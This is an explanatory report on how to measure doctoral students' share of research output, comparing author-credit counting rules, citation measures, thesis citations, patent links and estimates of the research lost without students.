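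Only 3.9% of the respondents were postdocs, and students outnumbered them by more than nine to one. In *Science*, there was roughly one postdoc author for every graduate student. Computer systems students therefore face much less competition from postdocs for first authorship, and counting students and postdocs together would distort the result less than it does in biology.

There are also many students in machine learning. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) analysed 2,385 completed responses to a survey about peer review. About 83% of respondents were academics, and around half of these were PhD students, or roughly 40% of all respondents. People with strong views on peer review may have been more likely to answer.

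Such samples can be quite inaccurate. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and 35% of respondents were students. Students made up 53% of the members of the field's main professional association. Neither number is a share of authors, but the 18-point gap shows how much the result depends on which group is sampled.

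In *Science*, graduate students were about one and a half times as common among first authors as among all authors. If the same held in computer systems, where students were 39% of survey respondents, they would be first authors on about 60% of papers. The lack of postdocs could push this higher. But each person counts once in a survey, and professors tend to be on more papers than students, so students' share of author places is probably below 39%. Their first-author share may be around half, but this is a guess.

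*Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) provides a public dataset of AI conference papers with their authors, institutions and countries, but these details don't show which authors were students.

The data for a proper count exist. Many machine learning conferences manage submissions through OpenReview, a website where authors have profiles. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) matched every author on the 19,814 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations to a profile. It collected each author's current institution, which would misclassify students who had since graduated. Some profiles also list past roles. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) used these histories to infer people's career stage, and used affiliations where there was no history. Someone could get a usable figure within weeks by looking up 400 randomly chosen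 first authors in this way and checking CVs where profiles were incomplete.

Researchers counting student-led papers would have to decide whether to sample submitted or accepted papers, and which conferences to include. Jurgens followed new researchers who started out with at least three first-author papers on NLP. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published mainly at NLP conferences, but by 2024 this had fallen to 74%. The share who published mainly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5% to 21%. Many of these newcomers are doctoral students, so a count limited to NLP conferences would miss a growing share of the papers that students in the field lead.

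### When the first author did not lead the project

Even when a paper's first author is correctly identified as a doctoral student, the student may not have led the project in the ordinary sense. The supervisor may have chosen the question, obtained the money and worked out the approach before the student arrived. Nearly all the students surveyed in Quebec had a supervisor's help in defining their project. Statements of who did what, where a journal publishes them, can help show whose idea the research was.

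The last author's name can mislead too, so any study that uses it to decide which group a paper belongs to will misplace some papers. In seven of Black and Stephan's papers, the last author was a student or postdoc. Four of these were in the earth sciences, where papers list authors in order of contribution.

Industry internships make student-led papers particularly hard to count in AI. A doctoral student may spend a summer at a company, work on a problem that a company researcher has chosen, use the company's computers and data, and come back with a first-author paper. *The Elephant in the Room* found that 81% of the American student authors it examined had some financial relationship with industry, as did 75% of the Chinese ones. These figures suggest that the number of papers from internships could be substantial, but they don't show what it is, because the relationships also include funding.

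The student was enrolled throughout, so the paper counts towards the first-author share under the usual definition. It is less clear whether it should count as university research. Black and Stephan required the last author to work at a university, so they would have left out any such paper with a company researcher as last author.

Including or excluding papers that students wrote as interns can change the result noticeably. Suppose a department's members publish 200 papers and doctoral students are first authors on 80 of them, 20 of which they wrote as interns. Including the internship papers gives a first-author share of 40%, which describes what the department's students do. Excluding them from both counts gives 60 of 180, or 33%, which is a better guide to what the department itself produces.

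## Dividing credit for papers with several authors

The first-author share counts students only when they are listed first. The credit share counts them in any position, but calculating it requires a rule for dividing credit among a paper's authors, and researchers have proposed many.

### Five counting rules

Whole counting and equal fractional counting give all authors of a paper the same credit. Three other common rules give more credit to authors listed earlier. Under arithmetic counting, credit falls by the same amount from each author to the next. Under harmonic counting, the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much as the first, and so on. Under geometric counting, each author gets half as much as the one before.

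| Rule | Credit for author *i* of *n* | Credit on a four-author paper | Students' share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 60% |
| Equal fractional | 1/*n* | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 15% |
| Arithmetic | 2(*n* + 1 − *i*) / (*n*(*n* + 1)) | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 19% |
| Harmonic | (1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) | 48%, 24%, 16%, 12% | 19% |
| Geometric | 2^(*n* − *i*) / (2^*n* − 1) | 53%, 27%, 13%, 7% | 20% |

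The last column describes 100 papers with four authors each. A student is first author on 25 of them and a middle author on 35, split evenly between second and third place. No paper has more than one student. Harmonic counting gives a first author 0.48 of the credit for a paper, so the 25 first places add up to 12 papers' worth of credit. The 35 middle places average 0.20 each, which adds another 7. Students therefore get 19 papers' worth of credit out of 100. Whole counting gives 60%, which is the participation share.

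The arithmetic, harmonic and geometric rules give students nearly the same share in this example, and how much that share differs from equal division depends on how often students are first author. If students were first on 50 papers and in the middle on 10, equal division would still give them 15%, but harmonic counting would give them 26%. If they were first on only five and in the middle on 55, harmonic counting would give them 13%.

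The rules also diverge as author lists get longer. With five authors, the first author gets 44% of the credit under harmonic counting and 52% under geometric counting, according to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*. With ten authors, the harmonic share falls to 34%, while the geometric share stays above half however many authors there are.

### How much the last author gets

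All three position-based rules give the least credit to the last author, who in most laboratory sciences leads the group. *The α-Index* (2026) points out that harmonic counting gives the last author of a six-author paper under 7% of the credit.

*Coauthored doctoral dissertations* (Hagen, 2014) describes a version of harmonic counting that gives a senior last author as much credit as the first author. These two split the two largest portions equally, and everyone else moves down a place. On a four-author paper, the shares are 36%, 16%, 12% and 36%, in author order. In the 100-paper example, this lowers the students' share from 19% to 14%, less than they would get from equal division.

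German medical schools use a similar rule to distribute money among their departments. It gives one third of the credit to the first author, one third to the last and the remaining third to everyone in between. Donner's *Investigation of the external validity of the 2004 German Science Foundation author contribution calculation recommendation* cites a survey in which nine of 18 schools followed this rule exactly and seven used an adapted version. The rule also gives students 14% in the example. So the treatment of the last author changes the students' share by about five percentage points, while the choice between arithmetic, harmonic and geometric counting changes it by less than two.

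Shared first authorship needs an adjustment too. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) found that equal-contribution notes in biomedicine mostly apply to people at the top of the author list. Hagen averages the credit for the positions they share, so two equal first authors on a four-author paper get 36% each instead of 48% and 24%. If a postdoc is listed first and a student second, this raises the student's credit by half.

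### Comparing the rules with what authors report

*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) examines which rule comes closest to the actual division of work, using applications for two Canadian awards, one for doctoral students and one for postdocs. Applicants had to list their publications and choose a range, such as 41–50%, for their share of the work on each. Their answers were confidential, so they had little reason to expect a co-author to see them. The data contain 46,910 claims by 5,547 applicants between 2016 and 2021.

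First authors of three-author papers claimed 77% of the work on average, second authors 41% and third authors 37%. These add up to 155%. Scaling all three down by the same factor gives 50%, 26% and 24%.

Donner and Vincent-Lamarre then calculated rank correlations between the claims and each rule's predictions. A value of 1 would mean that the rule ranked all the claims correctly, and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to the actual one. Equal division did worst, at 0.40. Arithmetic counting reached 0.64, and harmonic and geometric counting both reached about 0.75. Equal division was wrong by an average of 32.5 percentage points per claim, harmonic counting by 22.7 and geometric counting by 20.2.

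Those average errors compare the rules with applicants' unscaled claims. The claims are probably too high, so the comparison favours geometric counting, which gives first authors the most credit. Scaling the claims for three-author papers to add up to 100% changes the comparison.

| Three-author papers | First author | Second author | Third author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims as made | 77% | 41% | 37% |
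| Claims scaled down in proportion | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Claims reduced by 18 points each | 59% | 23% | 19% |
| Equal division | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Arithmetic counting | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Harmonic counting | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Geometric counting | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Harmonic counting is closest to the proportionally scaled claims, and equal division is furthest away.

### Do all authors exaggerate equally?

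Donner and Vincent-Lamarre assume that people overstate their work by the same proportion whatever their place in the author list and however many co-authors they have. Their own data count against the assumption about co-authors, since the shares of work people claim add up to 128% for two-author papers and 155% for three-author papers.

Other research also finds that exaggeration grows with team size. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reports a reanalysis of psychology authors' claims about their share of the work on joint articles, which added up to an estimated 205% for three authors and 261% for six. In an experiment at a Chicago museum, researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to teams of three or six and counted how often each person squeezed a handgrip. The visitors' claims added up to 104% in the small teams and 114% in the large ones. Because assignment was random,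 this shows that team size itself increases exaggeration. *Many hands make overlooked work* (Schroeder, Caruso and Epley) attributes the effect to people focusing on their own work, and so overlooking more of others' work when they have more colleagues.

This doesn't undermine the scaled figures for three-author papers, because their scaling factor was calculated for that team size alone. It matters more whether first authors exaggerate in the same proportion as later ones. The Canadian data can't show whether they do, because nobody asked the co-authors. If each author instead overstated their work by the same number of percentage points, the first author's true share would be 59% rather than 50%. Harmonic counting would still fit best and equal division worst, so the ranking of the rules is more certain than the exact percentages.

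There is some evidence that 50% is too low for doctoral students. Donner examined contribution statements, checked and signed by the relevant co-authors, in German-style article-based medical theses. First authors had done 73% of the work on average, close to the unscaled 77% in Canada. The sample was only 61 first authorships from 19 theses, and students probably included the papers they had worked on most. Still, the result suggests that first authors exaggerate less than proportional scaling implies.

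Exaggeration may not be the only reason the Canadian claims exceed 100%. The claims come from different papers, and applicants for competitive awards may do more than most authors in the same position. The claims also do not show what group leaders contribute, because a doctoral applicant listed last on a paper is rarely the group leader.

A measure that doesn't rely on self-reports is more useful here. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used the LaTeX macros described earlier and found that writing contributions decrease down the author list but rise again for the last author. The method favours people with many earlier papers, but the result still supports giving the last author more credit than ordinary harmonic counting does.

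To take this into account, Leibel averages every possible division of credit in which each author gets more than the next, then gives the second-largest share to the last author. With four authors, the shares are 52%, 15%, 6% and 27%. Students get 17% in the 100-paper example, which is a reasonable central estimate, with 14% as the low estimate and 20% as the high one.

No rule is likely to be best everywhere. *Rethinking the comparison of coauthorship credit allocation schemes* tested several on data from economics, marketing, psychology, chemistry and medicine. Harmonic counting did best overall, but the results varied between datasets.

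### What larger teams do to students' share

The average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024, according to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025). Among AI preprints, the average rose from about 4.4 in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the average for papers with only academic authors also rose, from roughly four to five.

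An increase in the number of authors per paper raises the participation share by itself, as the formula in the discussion of Quebec implies. If students hold 15% of all author places at random, going from three authors per paper to five raises the participation share from 39% to 56%, while dividing credit equally gives students 15% in both cases.

Leibel's figures for early-career researchers show how large this effect can be. They compare the first ten years of the careers of people who first published in 1996–1999 with those of people who first published in 2011–2014.

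| Field | Papers per person | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental sciences | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The increase in chemistry disappeared when Leibel used other reasonable databases and counting rules, but the fall in the life sciences remained. In the other three fields, output after dividing credit was roughly flat. A rising participation share is therefore weak evidence that students are doing more of the research, unless teams have stayed the same size.

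It is less certain how far this applies to doctoral students, because the main sample of 90,735 people has a ten-year minimum. Lowering the minimum to five years made the decline stronger, but still left out students who stop publishing soon after the doctorate, and their output may have changed differently.

A student who leads a paper also gets less credit when the team is larger. Hagen cites a study of two Scandinavian universities where a typical thesis contained four co-authored papers and the candidate earned 40% to 50% of the credit, or about 1.6 whole papers. Under harmonic counting, a first author gets more than 40% of the credit for a paper with up to six authors. If the last author counts as equal to the first, this is true only up to three authors. A student in a large group would need more papers than one in a small group to earn the same credit.

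The long growth in team size may now be ending in many fields. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) analysed more than 300 million publications and found that the average number of authors levelled off or began to fall in most fields after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The long decline of single-author papers slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found that in the journal PLOS ONE, teams led by non-native English speakers shrank from an average of 6.54 authors in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, but found no change among teams led by native speakers.

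Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined the contribution statements of 117,211 PLOS ONE papers. Since late 2022, fewer authors have taken part in each task than the earlier trend would predict, and each author has done a narrower range of tasks. The timing doesn't prove that AI tools caused these changes, though Matsui found that the return of single-author papers was generally weaker in fields that depend on laboratory work.

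If researchers use AI for coding or analysis that a student would once have done as a middle author, the participation share will fall. The amount of work associated with each position in the author list may also change, and the Canadian claims, which end in 2021, would not reflect this.

### Authors who did little or nothing

Every counting rule depends on the author list naming only people who belong there. Medical journals commonly follow the Vancouver guidelines, which require each author to contribute substantially to the study's conception, design or analysis, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and take responsibility for all of it.

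*Who deserves credit, who receives credit?* (Klempp, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 147 recent doctoral graduates of medical faculties in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, who had written article-based theses. Of these, 61% said that at least one co-author on their thesis papers had not met a criterion for authorship. About half reported a co-author who had not contributed to the design, analysis or interpretation, and 54% reported one who had neither written nor revised anything. A third thought the author order didn't match people's contributions.

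Only 12 of the 147 respondents had earned a PhD, and most had earned the German medical doctorate described earlier. Uppsala University nevertheless announced these results under a headline about six in ten "PhD students", in Holm Bodin (2026), *New study on authorship practices*. Klempp and colleagues recruited partly through social media and open links, and they acknowledge that people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. A similar Swedish survey, which used central registers and had a higher response rate, found lower figures of 39% for design and analysis and 40% for writing.

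The 61% is a proportion of papers, so the proportion of undeserving authors could be much lower. If each of a student's seven co-authors had a 10% chance of not deserving authorship, 52% of such papers would have at least one undeserving author. Some people who fail the writing criterion also did real work, such as collecting the data, so removing them would make the division of credit less accurate.

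*The person in power told me to* surveyed 1,336 PhD students from all disciplines in five European countries. About three in ten said they had given at least one undeserved authorship to someone in power, and half of these said that the person had told them to. This practice was much more common in the medical, natural and technical sciences than elsewhere. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* combined six surveys of health researchers and found that 26% thought a particular paper of theirs had an undeserving co-author.

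Removing undeserving authors would probably change students' overall share only modestly. If a quarter of the papers in the 100-paper example had one undeserving senior author, removing these authors would raise the students' share under equal division from 15% to about 16%. The participation share would stay at 60%, because no student would lose a place. If some students had received authorship for very little work, removing them would lower both figures.

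The student's share of credit can change much more on a single paper, particularly in fields where students publish with only their supervisor. In Times Higher Education's *Supervisors claiming co-authorship of PhD papers 'form of fraud'* (2026), Bruce Macfarlane, an education professor in Hong Kong, called it a "form of fraud" for supervisors to add their names to students' papers. He argued that supervision is part of an academic's normal workload and gives no automatic right to authorship. Removing a supervisor who did nothing from a two-author paper would raise the student's credit from 50% to 100% under equal division, and from 67% to 100% under harmonic counting.

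Several readers objected that supervisors often do contribute. One wrote that in biomedicine at least one supervisor nearly always meets the Vancouver criteria. Another pointed out that in the laboratory sciences the supervisor may have had the original idea and won the grant, and that psychologists routinely treat supervisors as co-authors.

Macfarlane's evidence comes from a narrower setting than the headline suggests. *Co-authorship as a traded commodity* studied early-career academics in education, whom an earlier summary by Macfarlane and Yeung, *Co-authorship, supervisory power and cronyism*, describes as assistant professors. The argument is strong where a supervisor only comments on drafts, as in much of education and the humanities, but weak where the supervisor designed the study. Winning the grant is not enough for authorship under the Vancouver guidelines, but someone who wins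 a grant has usually planned at least part of the research.

### Which rule to use

Whole counting is the right choice for finding out how many papers students helped to write.

Harmonic counting is a good default for estimating students' share of authorship in fields that list authors by contribution. It is best to also give a second figure that treats the last author as equal to the first, since the evidence on group leaders' contributions is limited. For the 100 papers, that means reporting a range of 14% to 19%.

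Equal division makes more sense where authors are listed alphabetically, or where hundreds of people sign each paper and a person's place in the list means little. It is also adequate for tracking changes over time, as long as students have not become more or less likely to lead papers.

Credit must be divided among individual authors. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) describes other methods that divide it among organisations or countries. If three authors work at one university and one at another, dividing by organisation gives each university half the credit but doesn't show how much of that half belongs to students.

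For a single research group, asking the authors is better than relying on a formula, because even geometric counting was wrong by an average of 20 points per claim in the Canadian data. Each author should be asked about everyone on the paper, because in the handgrip experiment, members of six-person teams claimed a total of 123% when they rated only themselves, and less when they rated their teammates first. Contribution statements can show who did which tasks, but usually not how much of each task a person did.

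## Comparing how often student papers are cited

Dividing credit shows students' share of the authorship, but not whether other researchers noticed the papers. The usual way to find out is to compare how often student papers and other papers are cited.

### From citation counts to a citation share

The first step is to choose a citation window, the period in which citations count. A fixed window, such as five years from publication, treats older and newer papers alike but leaves out the most recent ones. For Quebec, Larivière instead counted every citation since publication and relied on normalisation to correct for age. This works less well for very new papers, because a single citation can have a large effect on their score. If last year's papers average 0.5 citations, a paper cited once scores 2. In a young field such as AI alignment, a short window may be unavoidable.

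The next step is to remove self-citations, where the citing and cited papers share an author. Student papers tend to have more authors, so more people can cite their own work.

Normalisation then divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in biology, where the average is 40 citations, and 100 in mathematics, where it is 5. Students are authors on 50 of the biology papers and 10 of the mathematics papers, and every paper is cited at the average rate for its field. The student papers have 2,050 of the 4,500 citations, or 46%, because students are concentrated in biology. After normalisation, they have 60 of the 200 normalised citations, or 30%, the same as their participation share.

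Some researchers also normalise by type of document, because review articles usually attract more citations than reports of new research. Larivière did not, so if students write fewer reviews than professors do, the Quebec comparison is somewhat unfair to students.

Let *p* be the participation share, *a* the average normalised citations of student papers and *b* the average for the other papers. The citation share is

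*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 300 of 1,000 papers are student papers averaging 0.9 normalised citations, and the other 700 average 1.1, the student papers receive 270 of the 1,040 normalised citations, or 26%.

The citation share usually stays close to the participation share. If a third of all papers are student papers, their citation share is 29% when they average 20% fewer citations than the rest, and 38% when they average 20% more. A high citation share may therefore mean only that students work on many papers, so it is best to also report the average number of citations for student papers and for other papers.

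Averages can also be misleading, because a few papers receive a very large number of citations. Suppose the students in the example publish one more paper, and it receives 200 times the average number of citations. Even if citations to the other 300 student papers stay the same, the students' citation share rises from 26% to 38%, and the average for their papers rises from 0.9 to 1.56, well above the others' 1.1.

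The median would barely change. The percentage of student papers among the most cited 10% of their field and year would also change little, and might rise from 9.0% (27 of 300) to 9.3% (28 of 301). A geometric average also gives extreme values less weight, because it is calculated from the logarithms of citation counts. *National, disciplinary and temporal variations* (2015) used one to study whether papers with more authors have more impact. Comparisons of student papers with others should report at least one of these measures alongside the ordinary average.

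### Quebec's citation comparison

Larivière found that student papers received significantly fewer citations than other Quebec papers in health, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities, but significantly more in the natural sciences and engineering.

Most of these differences seem small, but Larivière published the averages as a bar chart without exact figures. *Supplementing citations to PhD theses with citations from Google Books* (Donner, 2018) describes student papers as close to the others in three of the four areas, with a notable gap only in the arts and humanities. The database also misses the most publications in that area.

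Larivière's explanation is that students have technical skill and curiosity, which are enough for good empirical work. Good theoretical work may take maturity and a wide knowledge of earlier literature, which come with age. If so, student papers would do well in the natural sciences and engineering and badly in the social sciences and humanities.

Larivière reviews two older studies of experimental physics that fit the first half of this idea. One found that junior researchers' results were more precise than senior researchers' and often settled controversies. The other found that students contributed significantly to research, though often in technical ways.

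Larivière's explanation is hard to reconcile with the results in health. Medical research is largely empirical, so students' papers should do well there, but they received fewer citations than other papers. The four areas are also too broad for a good test. If Larivière is right, students' papers should do worse in theoretical physics than in experimental physics, but the published comparison groups the two together.

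Student papers also differed from other papers in ways that have nothing to do with maturity.

| Area | Citations to student papers | Authors per student paper | Student papers with foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Natural sciences and engineering | More | Many more | Fewer |
| Social sciences | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Arts and humanities | Fewer | Slightly more | Not fewer |

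Larger teams may attract more citations because more people present and promote the work. Quebec's student papers had about twice as many authors as its other papers. The gap was widest in the natural sciences and engineering, where student papers and other papers averaged more than 34 and 23 authors, respectively. This is also the only area where student papers received more citations than other papers. A few large physics collaborations could account for much of that advantage, because their papers list hundreds of authors, almost automatically including some students. Repeating the comparison without papers that have more than, for example, 50 authors would test this. But team size can't explain why student papers received fewer citations in the other three areas, where they also had more authors.

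Papers with authors in several countries also tend to attract more citations. A shortage of foreign co-authors could therefore have reduced citations to student papers in health and the social sciences. It doesn't explain the result in the humanities, where there was no such shortage.

The supervisor's reputation is a third possible explanation. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* studied people who later became prominent in eight fields. Those with the most citations in their first five years were more likely to have published with someone already prominent. This correlation may not be causal, since well-known researchers can choose the most promising students, and the study leaves out everyone who never became prominent. Reputation could help explain the results in the humanities, where students mostly publish alone and so have no well-known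 co-author. It doesn't explain the results in health, where about 99% of student papers had co-authors.

None of these factors explains the whole pattern, and several probably act at once. A better test would compare papers from the same supervisor, field and year, with and without a student author. No published study appears to have done this for enrolled doctoral students.

Such a study would have to be careful about team size. Larivière remarks that student papers look as if the student had been added to an existing team as an extra author. If the student is the reason the team is larger, comparing only teams of equal size removes part of the student's own effect. The study should ideally report the result with and without adjusting for team size.

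### Early and late papers by the same person

*Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It covers 5.6 million biomedical papers published between 1980 and 2009. It measures experience as years since a person's first paper, so it can't separate doctoral students from other beginners. But it follows the same people over time, which the Quebec comparison did not.

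Yu and colleagues first compared all authors at each level of experience and found that citations per paper rose and then fell over the career. They then compared each person's papers only with that person's other papers in the same author position, adjusting for the number of authors, the size of their networks and the number of cities they worked in. In this comparison, citations fell steadily from the start of the career. Papers with the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than papers with the most experienced ones, a difference equal to 65% of the average. For last authors, the difference was 14 citations, or 48%.

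The two results differ because less successful researchers tend to stop publishing early. Suppose half of all students stay in research, and their papers have an average citation score of 1.4 while they are students and 1.2 afterwards. The other half write papers that average 0.6 as students and then leave. Student papers then average 1.0 and senior researchers' papers average 1.2, even though the researchers who stayed were cited more as students.

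This could explain Quebec's result in health. Student papers may have received fewer citations because many of the students would later leave research, while the professors were those who had stayed. One finding from Quebec is weak evidence against this explanation. Among students who published, those who had finished their degree by the end of 2007 did not have significantly more citations per paper than those who had not. But the second group included people still writing their theses, and many students leave research only after finishing their degree.

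The idea that researchers need years to mature therefore looks doubtful in biomedicine, but it remains an open question in theoretical fields. Yu and colleagues presume that creativity peaks earlier in mathematical and abstract fields, which is nearly the opposite of Larivière's view. Both could be right if proving a theorem depends mainly on talent, while interpreting a historical period depends mainly on having read a lot.

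### Are students' papers more original?

A paper can be original without attracting many citations, so some researchers measure originality separately. Yu and colleagues counted how many recently introduced concepts appeared in each paper's title and abstract. As people gained experience, they used fewer new concepts, cited older work and drew on fewer fields.

*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined more than 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 and found that teams with a higher proportion of first-time authors wrote more disruptive papers. Disruption is usually measured by whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the earlier work it was based on. For example, a new laboratory method is disruptive if people who use it stop citing the methods it replaced. Teams with more first-time authors also cited a broader and less standard range of work and combined it in more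 unusual ways.

Disruptive papers were generally cited less, but highly disruptive papers from teams with many beginners were cited often. Citation counts may therefore undervalue some of the original work that beginners take part in.

Beginners in this study only partly overlap with doctoral students, because students stop being beginners after their first paper and some beginners are undergraduates, technicians or physicians. It is also unclear whether beginners make papers more original, since new topics have little earlier literature to cite and may attract newcomers, which would produce the same pattern. Disruption was high when beginners worked with other early-career researchers or with co-authors who had produced disruptive work before, so who supervises a beginner may matter as much as the beginner's inexperience.

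### Being cited and being built on

Many citations are passing mentions. Reuse of a paper's method, data or code in later research is a stronger sign of influence, but it is harder to count, partly because researchers rarely cite software.

Removing self-citations can also hide real use. Suppose a student writes a simulator and publishes a paper on it, and five later students in the same group use the simulator and cite that paper. If the supervisor is a co-author on all six papers, all five citations are self-citations and drop out of the count. For a group that builds its own tools, it makes sense to report self-citations separately rather than discard them.

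The most direct way to find out whether later researchers used a paper's work is to read a sample of the sentences that cite it. Suppose student papers average 9 citations and other papers 11, and a sample shows that 25% of the citations to student papers come from researchers who used the method, data or code, compared with 15% for other papers. Student papers would then have fewer citations but more uses, about 2.3 per paper against 1.7. No large study appears to have made this comparison. Downloads of a dataset, or the number of other programs that depend on a piece of software, can also indicate use, though many downloads are never used.

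### Links to patents

Patents provide some evidence that research is used outside universities, because they often cite scientific papers. DOC-TRACK measured the distance between each paper that graduates published during their doctorates and the nearest patent. The distance is zero if a patent cites the paper directly, one if a patent cites another paper that cites it, and so on. To treat older and newer papers equally, the project counted only patents filed within five years of the graduate's paper.

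Depending on the country, about 1% to 5% of graduates were named as inventors on a European patent application filed during their doctorate. Indirect links to patents were far more common. Among graduates who had published during the doctorate, the share with at least one paper linked to a patent at any distance rose from 45–60% for 2000 graduates to 75–90% for 2018 graduates.

DOC-TRACK's figures are weak evidence for its suggestion that doctoral work is becoming more valuable for inventions, because graduates also published more. The 2000 graduates averaged about two to four papers during the doctorate, while the 2020 graduates averaged about four to six, and nine in Italy. If each paper has a 25% chance of being linked to a patent, independently of the others, a graduate with three papers has a 58% chance of at least one link and a graduate with six has an 82% chance. More papers per student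 could therefore produce the whole increase in patent links even if the average paper became no more useful.

Direct citations from patents are better evidence than indirect ones, since a long chain of citations may consist entirely of passing mentions. DOC-TRACK found that, among graduates with some link to a patent, the share with a directly cited paper stayed flat. Because a growing proportion of graduates had such a link, the proportion of all graduates with a direct citation rose. For example, if the share is always 30%, and the proportion of graduates with any link rises from 50% to 80%, the proportion with a direct citation rises from 15% to 24%. The growing number of papers per graduate could explain this rise too.

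The average distance to the nearest patent has increased since about 2013, although this may be partly because the patent data for recent years are incomplete.

These figures also lack a comparison group. Other scientific papers have many links to patents too. DOC-TRACK cites an earlier study that found a link for about 80% of the articles it examined, without the five-year limit. To tell whether student papers are unusually useful to inventors, researchers would need to apply the same method to papers from the same universities, fields and years that have no student authors.

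### Citations to theses

Some doctoral research appears only in the thesis, so a comparison of papers leaves it out. Larivière, Zuccala and Archambault (2007), in *The Declining Scientific Impact of Theses*, searched the reference lists of journal articles from 1900 to 2004 for theses, including master's theses. Theses' share of references fell until the Second World War, grew until the mid-1970s and then fell again. Between 1980 and 2004, theses made up 0.93% of references in the social sciences and humanities and 0.67% in the natural sciences and engineering.

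Many citations to theses came from the thesis authors themselves. In the natural sciences and engineering, more than 25% were self-citations, compared with 10% of all citations. In the social sciences and humanities, more than 15% were, compared with 5% of all citations.

Putting theses online did not reverse the decline in the share of references to theses, which became faster after 2001. Larivière and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The number of new doctorates in the United States peaked around 1973, at about the same time as this share, so there may have been fewer new theses relative to other publications. Students also began to write more article-based theses, and other researchers could then cite the articles instead. If the second cause is the main one, the decline is weak evidence that doctoral research lost influence, because the citations have moved to papers that already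 count as student papers.

Donner took the opposite approach, starting from a list of 421,526 German theses published between 1996 and 2016 and searching for citations to each. In Scopus, 87% had no citations. Adding citations from Google Books lowered this to 82%. British theses seem to be cited about as rarely. In *Google Books, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Mendeley for impact assessment*, Thelwall (2020) found that fewer than one in eight of 150,740 doctoral dissertations had a citation in Scopus.

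The overall German average of 0.55 citations per thesis is low partly because it includes the short medical theses described earlier. Without medicine, the average is 0.93. The average and the source of the citations also vary a good deal between fields.

| Field of German thesis | Citations per thesis in Scopus | Citations per thesis in Google Books |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.76 | 0.51 |
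| History | 0.45 | 1.76 |
| Law | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Chemistry | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Medicine and health | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Computer science theses receive about four times as many citations as history theses in Scopus alone, but the two are nearly equal when Google Books citations are added. Wider searches also find more citations in engineering. *Can Google Scholar and Mendeley help to assess the scholarly impacts* (2019) mentions a study of 612 engineering theses and dissertations at a South African university, about 41% of which had at least one citation in Google Scholar. Google Scholar also indexes dissertations, so some of the citations may come from students rather than established researchers.

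Theses receive few citations, but those citations seem to reflect quality to some extent. Donner's later study, *Citation analysis of Ph.D. theses with data from Scopus and Google Books* (2021), found that award-winning theses received far more citations than others, though the award may have drawn attention to them. Leaving theses out of a citation comparison probably changes little in chemistry, where students publish most of their results as papers, but it could leave out most of the attention that students' work receives in history, where few students publish papers and a thesis averages more than two citations.

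## Estimating how much research would be lost without the students

Unlike the other four measures, the marginal contribution depends on what professors, postdocs and technicians would have written without the students. Nobody can observe this directly, so the best studies look for cases where the number of students changed for reasons that had little to do with research.

### Marginal and average contributions

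Suppose a department has 50 doctoral students and publishes 100 papers a year. That is an average of two papers per student, but losing one student would not necessarily mean two fewer papers, because the average includes papers that professors wrote alone. The participation share doesn't measure the loss either, because the department might still have published some of the student papers without the students.

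A student's marginal contribution can be larger or smaller than the number of papers they co-author. Suppose a student co-authors three papers in a year. Without the student, a postdoc would have finished one of them, and the supervisor would have had time to write half of another paper. The student also repaired an instrument that a colleague needed for a fourth paper, on which the student isn't named. The marginal contribution is then 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 papers, although the student is listed as an author on three.

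The estimate also depends on whether we are measuring the loss to one university or to the world. If an American university turns away a student who then writes the same papers in Toronto, the university loses research but the world doesn't. Most of the evidence is about departments, professors or individual students, so it doesn't show how much research the world would lose.

### Using events abroad to isolate the effect of students

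Comparing large departments with small ones is misleading, because a good department attracts both strong professors and many students. Following one department over time helps, but if it hires a famous chemist, its papers and student applications may both rise, even if the extra students add nothing to its research.

Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2010), in *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, avoided this problem by using events in students' home countries. They studied 2,300 science and engineering departments, covering 23 fields at each of 100 American universities, between 1973 and 1998. The average department had 42 doctoral students, 15 of them foreign, and published 40 papers a year.

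China gradually lifted its ban on studying abroad between 1978 and 1984. Elsewhere, currency crises suddenly made an American degree much more expensive. These events changed the supply of students for reasons unrelated to any one American department, and affected some departments far more than others. The University of Texas at Austin gained more Chinese students than the University of California, San Diego, and electrical engineering gained more than biochemistry.

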